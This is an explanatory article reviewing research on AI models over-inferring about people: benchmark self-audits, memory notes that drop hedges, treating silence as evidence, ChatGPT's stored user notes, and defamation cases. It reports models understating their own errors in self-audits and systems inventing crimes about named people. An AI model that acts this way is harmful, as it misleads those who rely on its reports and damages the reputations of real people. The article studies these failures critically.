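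The self-reports were a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B labelled 13 per cent of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest rate of any model, but the judge labelled 49 per cent of them that way, the highest rate. Kimi K2.5 labelled 58 per cent of its claims as over-inference, and the judge labelled 43 per cent. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it by the judge's count. Sun and colleagues suspect that some models label their own claims more strictly than others do.

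With only twelve models, the 95 per cent interval for this correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models that reported the least over-inference. Without them, it is −0.33. A low self-reported rate is therefore no evidence that a model is careful, though it may not indicate carelessness.

The audit was more useful for comparing responses by the same model. Suppose we pair a response from the half in which the judge found more over-inference with one from the other half, both by the same model. The model's own audit gave the response from the first half the higher rate in 58 to 83 per cent of such pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For eight of the twelve models, the figure was 75 per cent or more.

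This result concerns whole responses, so it suggests that a self-audit can help pick out which profiles to check, but not that it can find the unfounded sentence in a profile. The comparison also mixes all six tasks, so a model could do fairly well just by recognizing that descriptions of homes contain more guesswork than gift suggestions do.

### Whether "probably" counts

The published examples suggest that a model could not have lowered its rate by hedging, and the judge's instructions contain no rule about hedges. In describing their results, Sun and colleagues quote the claim that a software engineer's apartment "probably has a modern, functional design" as an instance of stereotyping. Nearly the same claim appears in the appendix without "probably" and has the same label. The judge did accept a hedged claim that a user who was still watching anime at 4 a.m. "might be a night owl", but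 this would pass as a short inference even without "might".

If hedges don't count, MirageBench can't distinguish a model that presents a modern apartment as a guess from one that states it as fact. The 42 per cent measures how much unsupported content models produce, but not how confidently they present it. A developer who trained a model to lower this rate would teach it to leave out guesses, but not when to write "probably". The model might then stop making useful hedged claims, such as that Doyle probably has an engineering degree.

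A study of hedging would need to preserve each hedge when splitting a response into claims, assign the hedge a probability, and compare that probability with whether the claim is true. MirageBench already has some of what this requires, because its profiles provide known facts and its judge marked whether each claim was true. One could therefore calculate a Brier score for claims the profiles can settle.

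The mix of people in the benchmark would distort that score, though. Suppose a popular belief about engineers is true of 80 per cent of them. If the benchmark contained 50 engineers who fit the belief, 50 who don't, and 50 neutral ones of whom 40 fit it, the belief would be true of 90 out of 150, or 60 per cent. A model that correctly put the probability at 80 per cent for a real-world engineer would look overconfident. A calibration test should therefore either include people in realistic proportions or tell the model the proportions used.

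### Guesses that pile up in memory

Many assistants store what they learn about a person and reread it later, so an unsupported claim can become the basis for the next one. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot with two invented people. In each of eight rounds, a model received a new message from the person and updated its notes. GPT-5.5's notes contained an average of 18.5 inferred attributes per person after the first round and 125 after the eighth, an increase of about 15 per message. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5, while GPT-5.4-nano, which replaced most of its notes in every round, stayed at about 15.

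Some of this growth came from the instructions. The researchers told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and the notes had a section for predictions. New messages also justify some new inferences, and the researchers didn't report how many of the inferences they counted had support. It is more worrying that no model ever removed an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 noted in the second round that one person had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the note after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. But two people are far too few to show how often this happens.

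In a larger study, *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) compared 400 stored notes that models had written about long conversations with the conversations themselves, which came from two public test collections. Of the 391 notes they could classify, 78 (20 per cent) lacked adequate support. One conversation contained two separate details about a woman called Sharon Brown: she hoped to found a sports academy, and she had supportive friends. The stored note described her as already building the academy with her friends' support.

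Checking the notes before storing them did not solve the problem. Three models that Liu and Zhao used as checkers let through 59 to 90 per cent of the unsupported entries, depending on model and method. Repeated rewriting also coincided with more errors. With one model, the share of entries that changed an event's status, for example from planned to completed, rose from 16 per cent when it first wrote them to 78 per cent by the fourth round. Other things changed between rounds too, so the rewriting may not be the only cause.

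Hedges are especially easy to lose in this process because a system that shortens text tends to drop the words that seem least informative. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites earlier work in which 55 per cent of notes based on hearsay in conversation lost the sign that it was hearsay, compared with 7 per cent of notes based on business email. If a commenter on Doyle's blog writes "I think she's left the county", the system may store "Doyle has left the county", and a later profile would repeat that as fact.

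In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how models use such notes when deciding whether to grant someone access. The models relied on how confident a note sounded and largely disregarded its source. Most models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion and ignored a separate tag marking a note as unverified. Kwon recommends storing the original tentative wording. A second independent source also restored correct decisions.

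### Treating silence as a "no"

A model can also make mistakes by drawing conclusions from what a text leaves out. For example, it might conclude that Doyle has no children because her blog never mentions any. No experiment covered here tests this with real authors. The closest evidence comes from studies of records and documents, where researchers can control exactly what is missing.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a test that changes only the completeness of the record while keeping the question and the visible facts the same. One question asks whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model sees three paper titles, none of which contains the phrase. When the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, the right answer is no. When they come from a "highlights digest",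 the right answer is that one can't tell.

The main part of the test has 2,500 such pairs, which also cover student records, grant rules, medical warnings and legal rules. The second version is a partial record in half of the pairs, and in the rest it is complete but too narrow, such as a full list of papers from only one track of the conference. The table shows how often three fairly small models made each kind of error. The first number in each cell is the percentage of incomplete or too narrow records for which the model wrongly answered "no", and the second is the percentage of complete records for which it wrongly answered "unknown".

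| Instruction | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about completeness | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Rule stated | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, and "unknown" when in doubt | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |

Without a rule, all three models were more likely to answer "no" without justification than to answer "unknown" unnecessarily. Stating the rule helped, and step-by-step reasoning mostly helped further. But telling a model to answer "unknown" when in doubt can replace one error with the other. For Qwen, this instruction halved the unjustified "no" answers but more than doubled the unnecessary "unknown" answers. Similarly, a blanket instruction to be cautious about Doyle might stop a model from claiming that she has no children, but it might also stop the model from reporting that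 her name is absent from a complete register of licensed engineers.

The models did worst when only the type of source indicated that a record was partial. With phrases such as "highlights digest" or "activity feed", they correctly answered "unknown" in 0 to 28 per cent of cases across the four conditions that Min and colleagues treat as central. They recognized complete records in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Classifying these sources as partial is debatable, since a person might also take an "activity feed" to be complete, and the study reports no human results for comparison. Still, a personal blog is this kind of source, because it is obviously incomplete to anyone who thinks about it, but nothing on the page points that out.

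The problem largely disappeared when the text stated whether the list was complete. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models then got both versions right in 95 to 100 per cent of the pairs that contrast a complete record with a partial one. When only the type of source indicated whether the list was complete, they got both right in 6 to 15 per cent. So a system that collects posts for a profile should probably describe them to the model, for example as "forty posts from a professional blog, which leave out most of the author's private life".

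Min and colleagues found a similar weakness with real documents. They gave the models some of the paper titles from two conference proceedings and asked whether any title in either contained a particular phrase. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 67 per cent of the time, Haiku 28 per cent and Gemma 3 per cent. With the rule alone, Qwen always answered "unknown", even when it had the complete list.

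Larger models may do better on all of this. The test also allows only two answers, while a question about a person often calls for a probability. It shows whether a model treats missing information as a "no", but not whether the model would revise its estimate by the right amount.

### Confidence when half the evidence is gone

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), an older experiment, measured how much a model's stated confidence falls when evidence is missing. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with passages that helped to answer them, then removed about half the sentences from each passage. On school mathematics problems, where the passage explained the solution, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 99 to 96 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 97 to 77 per cent. GPT-3.5's confidence fell from nearly 100 to 96 per cent, and its accuracy from 95 to 67 per cent. The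 gap between confidence and accuracy was in the same direction on science questions, but smaller.

On trivia questions, both models' confidence fell slightly more than their accuracy. They had already learned most of the answers in training, so removing half the passage made little difference. A model won't have learned about an obscure bridge inspector this way, so the mathematics problems are the closer comparison. Both models are now very old, and judging a person's character is quite different from solving a mathematics problem. But a developer could easily adapt the experiment by removing half of Doyle's posts at random and checking whether the profile's confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

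### Overlooking what speaks in someone's favour

Missing evidence is easy to confuse with evidence that a model was given but did not use. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, gave models two specially written mystery stories and asked them to pick out the key sentences and name the people involved in the killings. In the second story, one of two adjacent sentences cast suspicion and the other provided an alibi. Across 37 usable runs with eight models, the models selected the incriminating sentence 25 times and never selected the alibi. In 31 of the runs, they accused the same three characters, none of whom was involved, according to Zou and Xu.

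This is a pilot, and the central comparison rests on a single pair of sentences. The story was written to mislead its readers, and results for human players, who may fall for the same tricks, have not yet been published. Asking for key sentences may also have steered models towards suspicion, because an alibi helps to solve a case only by eliminating someone. A model could have considered the alibi without listing it, although the accusations make that less likely.

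Public traces can have a similar structure even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose Doyle's furious email to the contractor appears next to a short note in which she apologizes and explains that a bolt had failed that morning. The note matters more, although the email is more striking. Before including an unfavourable claim, a profile system could search separately for passages that count against it. Zou and Xu did not test this, but they propose a related experiment that would mark the key sentences in the story for the models and check whether their accusations change.

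## What deployed systems have said and stored about real people

Experiments with invented people don't show whether the same errors occur in everyday products. Outsiders can rarely check, because the company that runs a chatbot holds the conversations and any notes the chatbot keeps. For one study, 80 ChatGPT users requested their own data under European privacy law and gave it to researchers.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

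Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations with it. ChatGPT's memory feature wrote short notes about a user and drew on them in later conversations. The researchers found 2,050 of these notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

ChatGPT wrote 96 per cent of the notes without a request. The researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory" and found 84 requests. They would have missed requests worded in other ways, but ChatGPT clearly saved most of the notes unprompted. In the conversations that produced any notes, it saved something from about one message in eleven.

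About 28 per cent of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, such as a name. About 7 per cent contained data that the law specially protects, most often about health, and 54 per cent of participants had at least one such note. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the notes, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on a sample of 100. OpenAI's documentation states that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks.

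The study also found psychological content, defined as any desire, intention, belief, emotion or piece of knowledge, in 52 per cent of the notes. Nearly three quarters of these notes recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. Some were more intimate, such as one that recorded a fear of failure in career decisions and another that recorded that the user had been feeling lonely at times. Loneliness may pass within weeks, so a model that rereads that note a year later without its date may describe the user as lonely when they no longer are.

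Dash and colleagues conclude that 84 per cent of the notes are directly grounded in what users wrote. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper measures grounding by how many of a note's words also occur in the user's history, which includes ChatGPT's earlier notes. The overlap with only the message that triggered the note was 47 per cent. A note can also reuse a word in a different sense. In "Give me bands like Nirvana", "like" means "similar to", but ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

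A second test is more informative. GPT-4o rated how well each note followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of notes | What the user asked for | What ChatGPT stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Questions to ask at the end of a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants more energy through a change of diet |
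| Weakly supported | 5% | Bands like Nirvana | The user likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | A cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

The last two rows total about 185 notes, or nearly three for each person who had any. This is far below the rates of over-inference in the laboratory, where the tasks pushed models to write more than the evidence supported. The count may be slightly too high, because GPT-4o had no access to uploaded files, and the name in the last row could have come from one. It may also be too low, because a guess in an earlier note could make a later note look well supported.

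Someone who asks for bands like Nirvana probably likes Nirvana, but they could also be making a playlist for a friend, or be a parent trying to understand a teenager's taste. The stored note leaves out both the "probably" and the request behind it, so the next model to read it can't tell the guess from a stated fact. "Asked for bands like Nirvana" would have been certainly true and hardly any longer. A wrong guess about music leads at worst to a bad playlist, but the same kind of guess from a question about the symptoms of bipolar disorder could record a worried sister as having the disorder herself.

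The percentages above describe an older version of ChatGPT's memory. According to *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026), OpenAI introduced a system in June 2026 that continually combines information from past conversations into a profile. Users can read a summary of what the new system remembers, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may be incomplete, so someone who wants to correct a mistaken "likes Nirvana" may not find it there.

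### Two profiles made from public writing

A user can object when ChatGPT gets something wrong in conversation, but a person profiled at someone else's request may never see the profile. The *Financial Times* columnist Jemima Kelly learned of hers only because the man who had requested it told her. In *My date used AI to psychologically profile me. Is that OK?*, Kelly (2025) recounts that he prepared for their first date by asking ChatGPT's "deep research" tool for a psychological profile of her, and it produced eight pages.

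The profile described her as "intellectually curious, independent-minded, and courageous in her convictions" and cited her stories about her own gaffes as a sign that she lacked ego. Her articles are good evidence of her opinions and of how she argues in print. But most people would guess that any opinion columnist is "independent-minded", so that description may owe more to her job than to her columns. The claim about her ego is based on her writing, but self-deprecating jokes are a standard technique in columns, and a vain writer can learn to use them too. Her stories show that she is willing to look silly in print, in episodes she chose and polished.

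A man can't learn much from any of this about how an evening with her will go. Kelly also doubted that the profile captured how she might feel and behave on a date.

She then asked Google's Gemini for a profile, which Futurism reports was ruder. It included a warning that others might find her directness confrontational and a suggestion that she was a stressed perfectionist, apparently based on the rigour and detail of her work. Rigour is weak evidence of stress, because newspapers expect it of all their writers and editors add to it. A disclaimer described the whole profile as "speculative", but did not mark the claim about stress as less certain than the one about directness, which anyone can check against her columns.

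The other case involves much more casual writing. In *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes pasting a user's last 1,000 Hacker News comments into a model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, with the instruction "profile this user". He found the results "startlingly effective". He published only his own profile, because quoting someone else's felt invasive, and wrote of it, "This all checks out!"

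Much of that profile consists of factual claims, such as that he keeps chickens and often programs from his phone on the train. He knows whether these are true, so his approval is strong evidence that they are accurate. It is weaker evidence for the description "generally good-natured", which few people would dispute about themselves.

His profile is also unusually easy to get right. The model identified him by name, which he thinks is probably because he often links to his own website. It could then add facts about him from its training data, such as that he helped create the web framework Django. Some of the profile may therefore not come from his comments, and a no-text baseline using only his name would show whether that is so. He has not seen the model guess any other user's name, and nobody has published a check of the other users' profiles.

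Willison mainly uses the method to avoid long arguments with people who have a history of arguing in bad faith. A user's latest thousand comments are well suited to checking for this, because they show how the user has argued on the same site. The comments are consecutive, so nobody has picked out the worst ones, though they omit whatever the user decided not to post.

The same comments are much weaker evidence about the rest of a person's life. The model described Willison as "combative when challenged" under the heading "Personality and debate style", but the comments are good evidence only of his debate style. The profile opens with a note that it draws on his comments, but none of its claims includes the word "probably".

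### False claims about named people

Any errors in the profiles of Kelly and Willison came from reading too much into real writing. But the false claims that reach regulators and courts often arise because the system had no evidence, or had evidence about somebody else. Hedging does not fix these errors. If the model invented the conviction, "He was probably convicted of murder" is as baseless as "He was convicted of murder" and could do nearly as much damage.

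In the clearest case of invention, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that ChatGPT falsely told him he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had breached its duty under European law to keep personal data accurate. The Irish authority has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb still listed as pending 20 months after filing.

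ChatGPT no longer produces the story about Holmen. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports that noyb links the change to an update that made ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person. The earlier version presumably had little or no information about him and made up an answer when it should have declined to give one.

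In the United States, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it produced an answer that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the allegation as entirely fabricated. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in 2025, partly because the journalist had seen several warnings about errors and could not reasonably have taken the answer for fact (Reason, *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*, 2026).

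The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has brought a similar suit over statements by Google's models that linked him to sexual assault and white supremacy, according to the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026). The suit is still pending. Google failed to have it dismissed in July 2026, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

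Web search reduces the need to invent facts, but it can supply facts about the wrong person, as allegedly happened in Google's summary about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. He filed a notice to discontinue his lawsuit on 29 July 2026, as Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. No court has therefore ruled on what the summary contained or why.

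AI systems can also confuse people who have different names but appear in the same story. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later worked as an FBI informant in prison, gathering evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. Keene alleges that in 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The system most likely confused Keene with Hall, though no court has established this.

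Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that, according to Keene, did not contain the false statements. Links to evidence are a good safeguard in a profile only if a person or program checks that the linked page supports the claim. Otherwise they make an error more convincing. When the judge let most of the case proceed in September 2026, he said that citations suggest to ordinary users that an overview summarizes verifiable facts, so many will not look further.

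Keene's case now also includes overreading. He amended his complaint in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists the new statements. He alleges that one overview from July 2026 called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and one from September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Both seem to start from his real conviction, since expunged, and go well beyond it. Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, and Keene has not proven his allegations.

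### Why lawsuits cannot give a rate

These cases can show that a particular failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often, because nobody knows how many answers about people the same systems got right. A handful of lawsuits would be consistent with one false accusation per thousand such answers, or one per ten million.

These errors are also not typical. Holmen found his by asking about himself, and Keene's family and friends saw some of the overviews, but an applicant whom a landlord rejects because of a false profile may never learn that it existed. The errors that lead to lawsuits are mostly accusations of crimes, which do obvious harm and which court records can often disprove. Someone whom a chatbot calls a stressed perfectionist is unlikely to sue, and no record could settle whether the description is true. The small number of lawsuits about overreading is therefore not evidence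 that overreading is rare. In ChatGPT's stored notes, where the researchers had a total, inferred or weakly supported entries were several times as common as unsupported ones.

Even the details of a known case can be hard to establish, because the same search may return different text the next day. Google says a warning about mistakes accompanies every AI Overview, but Keene says his lawyer's test searches showed no warning.

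To estimate an error rate, researchers could draw names at random from a public register, such as a list of licensed engineers, and ask a system the same questions about each person several times. They would save every answer in full and check the claims against records and with the people themselves. Such a sample would include people like Karen Doyle, whom a chatbot might describe wrongly for years without her knowing.

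## What readers take from hedges and caveats

Warnings about errors helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit, but a warning can determine who is liable without changing what most readers believe. Researchers find out what readers believe by varying the wording of an answer while keeping its content the same.

### Readers' confidence and the model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Each of the 301 participants in the United States saw a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants couldn't see these probabilities.

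When the models explained their answers in their usual style, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the model was more confident in the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers were more confident in the right one only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

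The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the responses from a bare statement of about 9 words to explanations of roughly 60 to 115 words. Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was surer and when the response was longer, although the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The eight-page profile of Jemima Kelly may therefore have seemed more trustworthy than a paragraph based on the same columns.

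To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

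Matching the wording to a model's confidence also requires that confidence to be informative. These models' confidence was informative for exam questions, but GPT-4's confidence ratings for personality traits were unreliable. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several earlier studies showing that models' hedges often don't reflect their internal confidence.

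### Hedges on medical answers

Hedges may be more useful when readers can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of its answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

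| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were too small to rule out chance. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no clue that an answer was wrong. The first-person hedges seem to have helped by making people check. In that group, 34 per cent of final answers after a hedge relied on the participant's own internet search, compared with 23 per cent after an unhedged answer. A landlord could respond to a hedge about an applicant by calling a reference, but a reader who can't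 check anything will benefit less.

Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges on the basis of this experiment, though it warns that such measures can backfire. The evidence for preferring the first person is weaker than this recommendation suggests, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People shown impersonal hedges agreed with 85 per cent of unhedged answers and 71 per cent of hedged ones. For people shown first-person hedges, the figures were 80 and 73 per cent. Perhaps first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal ones mainly affected the answers they were attached to. A profile needs the second effect, because doubt about Karen Doyle's patience is no reason to doubt that she reads German.

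Participants who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to attribute the AI's uncertainty to conflicting information or a hard question (52 per cent, against 41 per cent of those who saw first-person hedges). Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to attribute it to the AI's own limitations (21 against 7 per cent). Most of the uncertainty about Doyle comes from the limits of the evidence, so "The posts don't show how she behaves at home" is better than "I'm not sure how she behaves at home", which suggests that a better model might know.

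### What "likely" means

A hedge also has to mean the same thing to the reader as to the writer. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, cites several earlier reviews which found that individuals interpret words like "likely" fairly consistently but differ a good deal from one another. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50 per cent, and another at least 75.

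American intelligence analysts have long struggled with this. In 1951 they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility", a phrase that CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* later used as an example of ambiguity. The current US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) ties seven terms to ranges:

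| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Other organisations define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the range as 60 to 90 per cent at NATO and 66 to 100 per cent at the UN's climate panel. A claim with a 58 per cent chance of being true is therefore "likely" in Washington but not at NATO or the climate panel.

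A scale only helps readers who see it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what probability range the writers meant. They then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official range was 5 to 20, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent.

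With words alone, the range participants had in mind overlapped the official range by an average of 32 per cent. When the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap was 66 per cent. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up made little difference, and in an earlier study participants opened such a table only one time in eight. A profile should therefore give the numbers in the sentence itself, though even then many readers will have a somewhat different range in mind.

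Language models can introduce a further mismatch. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models interpret probability words largely as people do, with "possible" the least stable. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the words models attached to their own answers with how often those answers were right, and found that models' use of these words differed substantially from people's. Models often used "possible" for answers that were much more likely to be right than the word suggests to people. The two findings are compatible, because a model can interpret "possible" as people do and still attach it to answers that are usually right.

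### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

ICD 203 also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's *confidence* in the basis for that judgment, which depends on things like the quality and quantity of the sources. The two can come apart. Suppose Doyle has replied to 40 hostile comments, 30 of them politely, and a former colleague remembers four arguments with her in the office, three of which she handled politely. Both records suggest that she stays polite about 75 per cent of the time, so "likely" fits both. Now add four more cases to each, all of which went badly:

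Comments: 30 ÷ 44 ≈ 68%
Office arguments: 3 ÷ 8 ≈ 38%

The estimate for comments hardly changes, while the one for the office falls from "likely" to "unlikely". A reader who had seen only the word "likely" could not have known that new cases could so easily change the office estimate. A profile therefore needs a caveat about the evidence as well as a hedge.

To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For example, a hurried reader may take "We have low confidence that Doyle is likely to be patient" to mean that she is probably impatient. But the National Intelligence University points out that ODNI's directive never defined the confidence levels, so analysts have used them inconsistently. A profile is clearer when it describes the evidence ("four arguments that one colleague remembers") instead of labeling it "low confidence".

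### Descriptions that fit everyone

Developers can't find out whether a profile is well worded by asking its subject. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the psychologist Bertram Forer (1949) gave 39 students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were otherwise identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. When he asked the students how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, 34 of them gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

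On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements, and 38 students marked "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true. The students' opinion of the questionnaire was not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The harshest critic accepted only five and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the many studies that followed. People generally accept a generic description more readily if it is flattering or if they believe someone wrote it specifically for them, as an AI profile appears to be. Dickson and Kelly object to calling these people gullible, since many of the statements are true of them, as they are of almost everyone. In one experiment they describe, people rated a generic description as more accurate than their real test results but less individual.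 Anyone evaluating a profile should therefore ask its subject whether it distinguishes them from other people.

The effect extends to predictions attributed to AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing behaviour, labelled as coming from an AI, an astrological reading or a personality test. Favourable AI predictions had an estimated validity rating of 5.1 out of 7 in the study's reference group. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.2 points lower than favourable ones, and astrological predictions scored 0.7 points lower than AI ones. The study included no genuine predictions, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred them.

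Enthusiastic reports online are even weaker evidence. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of Chinese users who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes, notes that people are more likely to post about an astonishingly accurate prediction than about a dull or mistaken one.

A subject's approval therefore confirms only specific facts in a profile, such as Simon Willison's chickens. A subject's objection to an unflattering claim isn't conclusive either, because people resist such claims whether or not they are true. A better test would be to remove the names and obvious facts from Doyle's profile, mix it with profiles of four other bridge inspectors, and ask her friends to pick hers. If they chose correctly only one time in five, as they would by guessing, the description of her character would contain nothing specific to her.

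A hedge keeps the claim specific and states how likely it is. "There is a 60 per cent chance that Doyle's colleagues would rate her as more patient than the average inspector" is informative because it might turn out to be false. "Doyle is generally patient but can become frustrated when pushed" sounds careful, but it is vague rather than hedged, since it fits almost anyone and hardly anything she did could prove it wrong.

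A model can score well on vague claims without reading any of Doyle's posts. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to something true of everyone, its Brier score is (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001, where 0 is perfect.

### Three ways to rewrite a sentence

Suppose a model has written "Karen Doyle is a patient woman" on the strength of her forty posts. Here are three ways to correct it:

- With a general disclaimer: "Karen Doyle is a patient woman. AI-generated profiles may contain errors."
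- With a hedge on the claim: "There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that Karen Doyle is as patient elsewhere as she is in her posts."
- With a caveat about the writing: "Karen Doyle comes across as patient in forty signed posts on a work blog, but a public employee has reasons to sound patient there, so the posts probably make her look more patient than she is."

A general disclaimer leaves an overclaim in the text without marking it as doubtful. Neither Steyvers nor Kim compared a general disclaimer with a hedge on a specific claim, but Wintle's results suggest that readers make little use of information placed away from the words it explains.

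The evidence most directly supports using hedges. Readers in Steyvers's and Kim's experiments were less confident in an answer when it expressed doubt, and Wintle's readers understood a probability word much better when its numerical range was given in brackets.

Readers learn from the caveat where the doubt comes from and which way the evidence leans, but they have to work out how far to adjust. They will probably adjust too little, as many participants did in experiments by Jones and Harris and by Enke.

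If there is room for only one correction, the evidence favours the hedge. With slightly more room, a profile can include both:

"Karen Doyle writes patiently about technical matters. There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that she is as patient elsewhere. This estimate is based on forty signed posts from a work blog and already accounts for the reasons a public employee has to sound patient."

Without the last clause, a reader who sees both a low estimate and a warning about flattering evidence may lower the estimate a second time.

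This preference is an extrapolation, because the experiments on hedges used exam questions, trivia, medical facts and intelligence reports, while Forer and Lee used descriptions of people but did not vary the hedges. Researchers could test it directly by taking authors whose friends have already rated their patience and writing several versions of each author's profile with different hedges. Each reader would see one version and estimate how likely it is that the friends rated this author above average. The best wording would be the one that gave readers the lowest Brier score.

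### The case against heavy hedging

Critics of hedging argue that readers skip it and that it obscures the claims a model can support. There is some evidence for the second point. When Kim's search engine was right, an impersonal hedge reduced the share of people who answered correctly from 95 to 83 per cent. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92 per cent after "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. If a model expressed strong doubt before every claim about Doyle, many readers would reject the true claims along with the doubtful ones.

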